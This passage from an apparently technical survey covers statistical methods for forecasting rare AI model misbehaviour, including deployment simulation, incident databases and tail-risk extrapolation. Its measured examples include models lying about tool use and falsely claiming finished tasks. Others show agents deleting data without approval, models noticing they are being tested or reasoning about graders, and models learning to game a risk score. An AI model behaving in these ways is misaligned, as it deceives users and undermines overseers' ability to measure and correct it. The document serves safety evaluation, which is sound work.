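Release counts alone rarely justify a decision either way. A developer can sometimes do better by counting a more frequent precursor, such as attempts by a model to get around an access restriction, and estimating separately how often the precursor leads to serious harm. The second estimate may be a guess, but other people can examine it.

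### Partial pooling

A developer with little data on one model can use data from other models. At one extreme, it ignores the other models, and the estimate depends on a few incidents. At the other, it merges all the data into a single rate, which the model with the most incidents can dominate. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset*, a 2025 study of young psychiatric patients with autism, illustrates the second problem, since one patient accounted for about a quarter of the 4,871 episodes.

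Partial pooling moves each model's estimated incident rate towards the group average, and moves it furthest for the models with the least data. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) uses this kind of method for side effects counted at different hospitals in a clinical trial. In the simplest version, the developer adds imaginary exposure to each model's record, with incidents at the group's average rate. The example below uses invented counts for four models. The group average is 50 incidents in 500,000 turns, or 10 per 100,000, and the developer adds 100,000 turns with 10 incidents to each record.

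| Model | Incidents | Turns | Raw rate per 100,000 | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 200,000 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| B | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 8.3 |
| C | 4 | 20,000 | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| D | 16 | 260,000 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

Pooling removes most of the large difference between the raw rates of models B and C, which comes from four incidents, but keeps most of the difference between models A and D. The 100,000 added turns were chosen for this example. A full statistical model estimates how many turns to add from the data, adding more when the models' rates differ little more than they would by chance.

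The method assumes the developer has no reason to expect one model's incident rate to differ from the others'. If model C is the only one with access to users' email, its high rate may be real, and pooling would hide it.

Pooling across kinds of harm needs more care because their rates differ widely. GPT-5.2 fabricated facts more than 300 times as often as it produced extremist content, so an average of the two rates would be a poor estimate of either. Pooling the changes in rates from one model to the next makes more sense. Williams and colleagues report that, across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. A developer with little history on a similar harm might therefore start by assuming about an even chance of a change that large.

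### Clustered prompts

Those 27 cases come from only three releases, and a single change in training may have shifted several rates at once, so they carry less information than 27 independent cases would. The same problem arises within a test when a developer samples many replies to each prompt. A prompt that fails to provoke misbehaviour once will probably fail again, so further replies to it add little information.

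The standard correction divides the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026) used 2,400 answers, 20 for each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), so here it would be about 2.4 times as wide as for 2,400 independent answers.

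Clustering raises the upper bound more when a test finds no incidents. Suppose the 100,000 turns were 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of only 0.05 between replies to the same prompt (invented figures). The design effect would be 5.95, which reduces the effective sample to about 16,800 turns and raises the upper bound from 3 to roughly 18 per 100,000. This bound is approximate because the design effect is a correction for variances. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval for the nominal count and an interval from a model that represents the clustering directly.

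Clustering does not always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) studied people's preferences between models' answers. Prompts seldom recurred, and correcting for clustering changed almost nothing. OpenAI's production samples are probably closer to this case, since they appear to contain about one graded turn per conversation, although the same user may appear more than once. The correction also depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

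### Drift and the time window

All these intervals assume that the rate stays constant while the developer counts incidents. But Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's weekly rates typically changed more within one deployment than between successive models. Changes between models were larger only among variations above the 75th percentile.

Some of the weekly movement may be chance. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week, so a week with three cases would look like a doubling even if the underlying rate hadn't changed.

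If the drift is real, a rate from an old or long window can be precise and still wrong for next month. OpenAI used long windows because they cover more kinds of use, but its team later thought the most recent traffic might have been better. Rarer behaviours need longer windows. One week of GPT-5.2's sample would contain about 18 cases of lying about tools, enough for a rough current rate, but estimating the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm would require data from most of the deployment. A developer can also report the highest and lowest rates from periods long enough to contain a reasonable number of incidents. If the break-even rate lies between them, the decision should not rest on the average alone.

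### Public incident databases

For rare and serious incidents, a developer will want to add other companies' experience to its own. Public databases are the obvious source, but most depend on news reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, against California's reports on self-driving cars. The state requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year.

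The database and the state's collision records hardly agreed. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, which was not statistically significant even after allowing for a reporting delay of up to six months. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort months into phases, such as rapid expansion. The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They used the database counts to forecast that self-driving incidents would return from rapid expansion to a steadier phase. Because those counts track collisions so poorly, this is better read as a forecast of what the press will report.

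Reporting delays make the most recent incident counts too low. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median was one day for deepfakes since 2021, so a correction derived from one kind of incident may be badly wrong for another.

Without exposure data, a falling rate can look like a rising one. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries in the database for their self-harm question in 2024 and 12 in 2025. From usage figures and OpenAI's published data, they estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful reply from 2.4 million to 4 million. Entries therefore increased sixfold while the estimated rate fell from 60% to 33%. Both percentages may be too high, because the researchers used OpenAI's results for especially challenging conversations and assumed that other companies' chatbots behave similarly. Even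 so, a developer that inferred a rising base rate from the increase in entries would probably have been wrong about the direction.

Selective reporting is harder to correct because it varies by harm and company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that media-based databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone reports. The bias can also change over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases reporting, but individual incidents get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Its authors suspect that the second effect is much stronger.

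A developer's own logs are usually the better source for a rate because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, companies can collect much fuller data on their own systems. Public databases are more useful for finding kinds of failure the developer has not yet seen, and for setting a minimum for the rate. If news reports show that 30 releases of some kind of product led to serious incidents, and companies made at most 200 such releases (invented figures), the rate for that class was at least 15%. A developer that accepts the class as comparable and has a threshold of 10% can act on that without knowing how many incidents went unreported. If its threshold is 20%, it cannot decide from the database alone, because the true rate could be above or below 20%.

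## Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour before release

A base rate describes models that people have already used. To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a developer needs to see how it behaves in ordinary use, which doesn't exist before release. Deployment simulation approximates that use by giving the new model conversations that people had with its predecessor.

### How deployment simulation works

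Williams and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and remove the reply and everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write a new reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Audit the new replies, which means searching them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
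4. Add any important discoveries to the list of tracked behaviours, then freeze the graders so that their instructions can no longer change. The share of replies that a grader labels bad is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If a user sent three messages to GPT-5.2 and the sample includes the second, OpenAI keeps the first message, GPT-5.2's reply to it and the second message, then has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The user never sees that reply, so the simulation cannot show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

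Freezing the graders keeps the comparison fair, because a grader that became stricter after release would make the model look worse than forecast. But frozen graders can still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate.

### The data

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 outcomes cover only two weeks, starting a week after release, so they don't measure how accurate the forecasts would have been over several months.

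OpenAI tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the model. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to be working in the background, but one is the model mentioning in its reasoning that it is in a test.

The sample leaves out business accounts, outside developers' software, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, the coding agent Codex, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat for sensitive subjects, so the rates for self-harm or sexual content could differ in the missing conversations.

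### How accurate the forecasts were

The correlation of 0.91 and the median error of 1.5× cover 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 behaviours in each of the three later models. The team fixed only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes and worked out the other 40 in retrospect. OpenAI also warns that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger than the median.

For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The table lists the other five, with rates per 100,000 turns and calculated errors.

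| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7× |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Claims of real-world experience | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× |

All five forecasts were too low. Williams and colleagues also list 18 retrospective forecasts for earlier models, covering nine kinds of disallowed content. Five of those were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were underestimates. These ten misses probably share some causes, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Still, on this record a developer has more reason to doubt a reassuring forecast than an alarming one.

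### Calculator hacking

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for a model passing off browser calculations as searches, a behaviour that began with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 turns. OpenAI forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Over ten million turns, a developer relying on the forecast would have expected 170 incidents and seen 3,520.

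Chance cannot explain a forecast error this large. If OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations, the size of its GPT-5.2 sample, the forecast was based on about three bad replies. At the rate observed after release, the replay would have produced about 70.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to the simulated environment. They suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from the real product, which they say they have since fixed. Forecasts of browser-tool misuse would plausibly be less accurate than most, because a model can misuse the tool only if the simulation provides one that works in the usual way. The team concedes that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. OpenAI adds that even occasional large errors make a predicted increase harder to interpret, since the increase could be an artefact of the simulation.

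### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Once the new model is in use, the developer can tell these two causes apart by taking real conversations with the new model and replaying them using that same model.

This second replay uses the same model and mix of conversations as real use, so any difference between their rates comes from the environment. It uses the same model and environment as the original forecast, so any difference from the forecast rate comes from the changed mix.

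The table applies this to three forecasts from Williams and colleagues. Rates are per 100,000 turns, and the last three columns contain calculated values.

| Model and behaviour | Forecast from older conversations | Replay of its own conversations | Observed | Error from changed mix | Error from environment | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, hate | 20.2 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 1.88× | 1.00× | 1.88× |
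| GPT-5.1, harassment | 38.6 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 1.13× | 2.06× | 1.82× |
| GPT-5.2, violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.23× | 1.05× | 4.02× |

For hate, the simulated environment was almost perfect, and the error came from the change in conversations. For harassment, the simulated environment halved the rate while the older conversations raised it slightly, so the two errors partly cancelled and made the simulation look more accurate than it was.

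For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. OpenAI considers this good news because it expects software to be easier to fix than changes in what users do. The violent wrongdoing forecast is a reason for some caution about that conclusion, because its error was larger than 2.5× and came almost entirely from the changed mix, although the forecast rested on only about a dozen bad replies.

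A developer cannot replay the new model's conversations before release, but it can test the replay environment by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model and comparing the resulting rates with those already observed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

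This check would have revealed the harassment problem before GPT-5.4's release. A simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6, but the observed rate was 56.0. The check is less informative if the new model uses its tools differently from the old one, because it then depends on parts of the environment that the old model seldom used.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, repositories and network services. The developer often cannot recreate all of these as they were when the task first ran. It also cannot safely connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because the model might delete or leak data during the test.

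Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this simulator writes a plausible response. They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command can get the same result as before, including a failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
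- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the endings apart. Each aid raised this rate on its own, and combining them raised it further.

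A simulation can end realistically and still give an inaccurate rate of misbehaviour, so the more relevant test is whether it reproduces known rates. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the simulated rates were close to those in real use, roughly within the margin of error. The original conversation is less useful when a new model takes a very different route through a task, which is also when the developer most needs a forecast.

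OpenAI reports that for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, the simulated version won 42% of such comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the judge this time, so the lower figure could mean a less realistic simulation or a better judge.

### Why hard prompts give different answers

Developers also test new models on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. It can show that one model misbehaves less on such prompts than another, but not how often users send them.

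On extremist content, for example, none of the four models failed any of the hard prompts, so the test predicted no change at any release. But the observed rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

Williams and colleagues tried to convert the hard-prompt scores into rates. For each kind of content, they fitted a line to the log scores and log observed rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, which gave a prediction of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the forecast from deployment simulation was 12.0.

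Simulation was more accurate than these converted scores for 6 of 9 kinds of content. A test gave a p-value of 0.047, but the team does not treat the result as confirmatory because it corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Simulation did better than hard prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right 12 times and hard prompts 7 times. Three of the six hard-prompt failures were the ties on extremism. Across all 27 cases, including those with little change, the gap was smaller, with simulation right 20 times and hard prompts 16. Both methods predicted that sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

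Hard prompts are still better than simulation for finding severe failures that a random sample of conversations is unlikely to contain. A developer needs them to learn whether a model can be provoked into something dangerous, but also needs to simulate ordinary use to estimate how often that will happen.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real conversations, simulated conversations and six groups of conventional tests. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript as real use or a test. They also used monitors to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how others would oversee and grade it.

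| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

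A model may be able to identify a test when asked without thinking about it while answering. The classifier labelled every transcript from SWE-Bench, a public set of programming tasks, as a test, but the monitor found no mention of an alignment test in the model's reasoning on those tasks. The lower two rows of the table are therefore better evidence of whether recognition could have changed the model's behaviour.

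By all three measures, simulated conversations resembled real ones far more closely than conventional tests did. Models showed slightly fewer signs of suspecting a test in the simulations than in real use. A commenter in an online discussion of Williams and colleagues' announcement suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test. If so, a low rate of suspicion could partly mean that too little goes wrong in the simulation.

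### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI used this method again for GPT-5.5, replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations and publishing the estimated rates of disallowed content. By July 2026 it had not checked those estimates against outcomes because, according to the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison to be feasible. A developer can probably avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them once more on the new model's conversations, even after adopting better graders.

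The GPT-5.6 forecasts cover only Sol and are mostly given as changes from GPT-5.5. OpenAI simulated both models and compared the simulated rates, so that flaws affecting both would largely cancel out. This can reduce error, as it did for harassment in earlier models. The simulated rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 37.6 and 36.5, far below the observed 56.0 and 63.4. The simulated rate fell 3% between the two models, while the observed rate rose 13%. The simulated change was therefore in the wrong direction, but its error was much smaller than the error in the simulated rates themselves.

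OpenAI forecast that disallowed content would be about as common with Sol as with GPT-5.5. It found four changes that seemed too large to be chance:

- disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns;
- bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%;
- concealed uncertainty would fall by 10%;
- false claims to have completed a task would fall by about 30%.

OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many behaviours at once. If it tested about 20, as in the earlier study, it should expect about two statistically significant changes even between identical models. The simulation contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong about the same behaviour.

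OpenAI also simulated Sol as a coding agent for its own employees. It counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The simulation predicted more of these from Sol than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of Sol's use inside the company found an increase of similar size. This is a useful check on the method, but it was easier than forecasting a public release because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of Sol and were therefore closer to the use being predicted.

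### What the simulation can miss

Graders need to read a model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, such as fabricated facts. If future models reason less openly, graders will find fewer cases both before and after release, and the forecasts could still look accurate while the true rate rises. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is already less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the effect on forecasts is uncertain. When Williams and colleagues tested this with public conversations, the average error for misaligned behaviour was 2.5× when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1× when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

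An audit can be expected to find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it is fairly common. For its audit of 700,000 turns from real GPT-5.4 conversations, the team calculated a threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 turns. The team assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten to find. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%, each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires an expected count of about 20 in the 700,000 turns. The audit found no new behaviour.

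By the same calculation, a pre-release audit that simulates 200,000 conversations has a threshold of about 1 in 10,000, three and a half times as high. The assumption that ten cases are enough is mostly untested. The evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. A common behaviour can also stay below the threshold if the simulation doesn't closely match real use. The simulation of GPT-5.4 produced only about three cases of calculator hacking, so if that model had been the first to do it, the audit could easily have missed it.

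For behaviours that OpenAI already tracks, one clear case is enough to show that the problem exists, but the method can still miss rare ones. OpenAI says these experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases, yet 300 million turns of real use would contain about 1,500. A million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

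## Estimating harms too rare to appear in testing

The rarer a harm is, the less practical it is to wait for it to appear in a test, so a developer has to estimate it from other information. The developer can measure how close the model came to failing, sample from an altered copy that fails more often, use earlier evidence of safety, or study the events that would have to come before the harm.

### What a clean test can show

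Kaur works out the value of a clean test, one without failures, by comparing two possible harm rates. One is a rate p that the developer would find unacceptable. The other is p/2, which it would accept. Kaur chose half because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n at the higher rate and (1 − p/2)^n at the lower one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the risk is high than if it is low:

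likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

The posterior odds that the model has the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Under Kaur's release rule, if an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the posterior odds must be at most 1 to 100. With even prior odds, the ratio must therefore be at most 0.01. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6, so np/2 must be at least 4.6, and n must be at least 9.2/p. By the exact formula, the developer needs 915 clean trials if the harm rate p is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

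These numbers depend on the starting assumptions. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of 0.5%, 459 clean trials would be enough to reject a rate of 1% by the same standard. With Kaur's original rates, 478 would be enough if the developer began with odds of only 1 to 9 that the model had the higher rate.

This pair of hypotheses also makes the test harsh. A model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would fail four or five times in 915 trials on average and would have only about a 1% chance of no failures, so a developer that required zero failures would reject nearly every such model. If a model does pass, its true rate is probably below both hypothesized rates, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.33%.

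One failure in 520 trials can be reassuring. A model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times, so a single failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly 7 to 1. For rarer harms, a failure is much more informative than a clean result. If the candidate rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, one failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by about 0.3%.

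Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an example of a practical limit. With that many, a clean result can shift the odds by a factor of 100 only if p is above about 1 in 11,000, and by a factor of two only if p is above about 1 in 72,000.

Skilled attackers can learn more from each trial. Suppose a team's methods succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide against a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the same methods succeed against 85% of safe models, the ratio is 2/3, so a failure is much weaker evidence of safety. The team therefore needs to try its methods on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe, but Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the results of such checks. A campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial because the attackers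 choose each prompt based on the last reply.

Running more trials cannot make up for queries that the test leaves out. A model could pass every prompt in a test and still fail on a kind of query that only real users send. Kaur found that prompts in two public safety tests were about three times as similar to one another as to real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and real attacks may resemble the test prompts more closely than ordinary queries do.

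### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a single refusal does not show how likely it was to comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Queries differ in this probability even when none of them produces a failure in testing, and the highest values indicate what to expect from a larger set of queries.

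The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log(probability)), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel.

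Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the highest probability of causing a failure is 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) and the tenth-highest is 1 in 100 million (10^−8). These figures are invented. Each tenfold increase in rarity halves the exponent. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1. Even though the test contained no failures, the developer would expect some users to find queries that cause a failure about one time in ten.

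Jones and colleagues also use the line to forecast how many queries will exceed a given probability of producing a harmful output, and how likely at least one harmful output is if each query gets one reply. The second figure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause harm. For example, it is about 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output.

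The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000, and in some cases up to 500,000. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the prediction was wrong by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. "Misuse" means giving instructions for dangerous substances, and "misaligned actions" are choices, such as seeking power, made in answer to multiple-choice questions.

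| Quantity forecast | Error of extreme-value fit | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misuse (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, misuse (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

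The extreme-value fit was better every time, but an error of 1.7 still means an estimate is off by a factor of 50. The baseline is another forecast rather than a previous model's rate, so these results don't show whether the method beats a base rate. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error for the highest probability was only 0.17.

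*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two assumptions that the method depends on. The line has to stay straight as far as the developer extends it, and the test queries have to include the kinds that will be most dangerous in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that defeats the model's training. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but 100,000 real queries would contain about ten. A line fitted to a test without them would describe only the other queries.

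Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They used a test set to forecast the highest probability, across a larger set, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts.

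Jones and colleagues had found the opposite, as only 34% of their misuse forecasts for the highest probability were too low. The difference may come from the queries. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of ranking the top scores tends to raise the forecast, while leaving out kinds of query lowers it. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries from a single prompt, so their test sets probably missed fewer kinds than a sample of real traffic would. On this evidence, a developer should not treat the method's estimate as an upper limit.

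Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In their two main experiments, a password game and a simulated maze, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so the developer should also check it with measurements not used in training.

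### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The extrapolation needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring these can take many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies from each of five open-weight models to each of 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

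Importance sampling can estimate these probabilities with fewer replies. The developer samples from a proposal model, an altered copy of the target that gives harmful replies more often, and then corrects for the alteration. For k sampled replies, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_target(x)/P_proposal(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge labels reply x harmful and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are the target's and the proposal model's probabilities of producing x. The sum runs over all k replies.

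Suppose the target gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the proposal model gives it once in 5. In 500 samples, the proposal model gives it about 100 times. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a harmful reply, because the target is 2,000 times less likely to give it. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is the target's true rate. If the developer had sampled the target 500 times instead, it would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the reply.

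The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the target can. But a single estimate may be badly wrong if the two models tend to fail in different ways. Suppose the target also gives a second harmful reply 3 times in 10,000, bringing the true total to 4 in 10,000, but the proposal model gives that reply only once in 10,000. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will not include the second reply, and the estimate will be close to 1 in 10,000, with no sign that anything is missing. When the reply does appear, it counts as 3 harmful replies and raises the estimate to about 61 in 10,000.

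Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can be enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They could check this only against 10,000 direct samples, which would contain about one failure at that rate, and they excluded queries with no failures in those samples. The method's accuracy is therefore least certain for the rarest harms, where it would be most useful to developers.

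The judge's false flags inflate the estimated rate, as with OpenAI's graders, and drawing more samples does not remove them. The method currently requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

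A precise estimate for one query does not give the rate of harm in deployment, because rewording the query can greatly change the probability. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one case, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. The developer therefore needs estimates for many queries, in proportions that resemble real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which presents a different sampling method, suggests using such estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. This would remove some of the error in the scores, but not the error from leaving out some kinds of query.

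### Combining clean tests with prior confidence

Developers often have reasons for confidence in a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that confidence with test results. But the usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify that much detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. The method then finds the set of probabilities consistent with that belief that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars.

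Suppose the claim is that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the system has passed 100,000 independent trials without a failure. The worst case puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in a million, the highest rate the belief allows, because lower rates would make the clean result more likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 100,000, where the claim is false but a clean result is as likely as it can be. The chance of a clean result is e^−0.1, or 0.905, at the lower rate and e^−1, or 0.368, at the higher one. The worst-case confidence in the claim is therefore

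(0.9 × 0.905)/(0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957, or about 96%.

The tests raised confidence from 90% to 96%, so most of that confidence comes from the initial belief. The table gives the results for other initial beliefs, calculated the same way.

| Prior confidence in a rate below 1 in a million | Worst-case confidence in a rate below 1 in 100,000 after 100,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
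|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 71% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 96% | 83,000 |

Without a prior belief, the standard formula requires about 300,000 clean trials for 95% confidence, although "confidence" means something different in that formula. Strong prior evidence considerably reduces the number of tests needed, while weak prior evidence increases it. No amount of clean testing gives any worst-case confidence that the rate is below the 1 in a million specified in the original belief.

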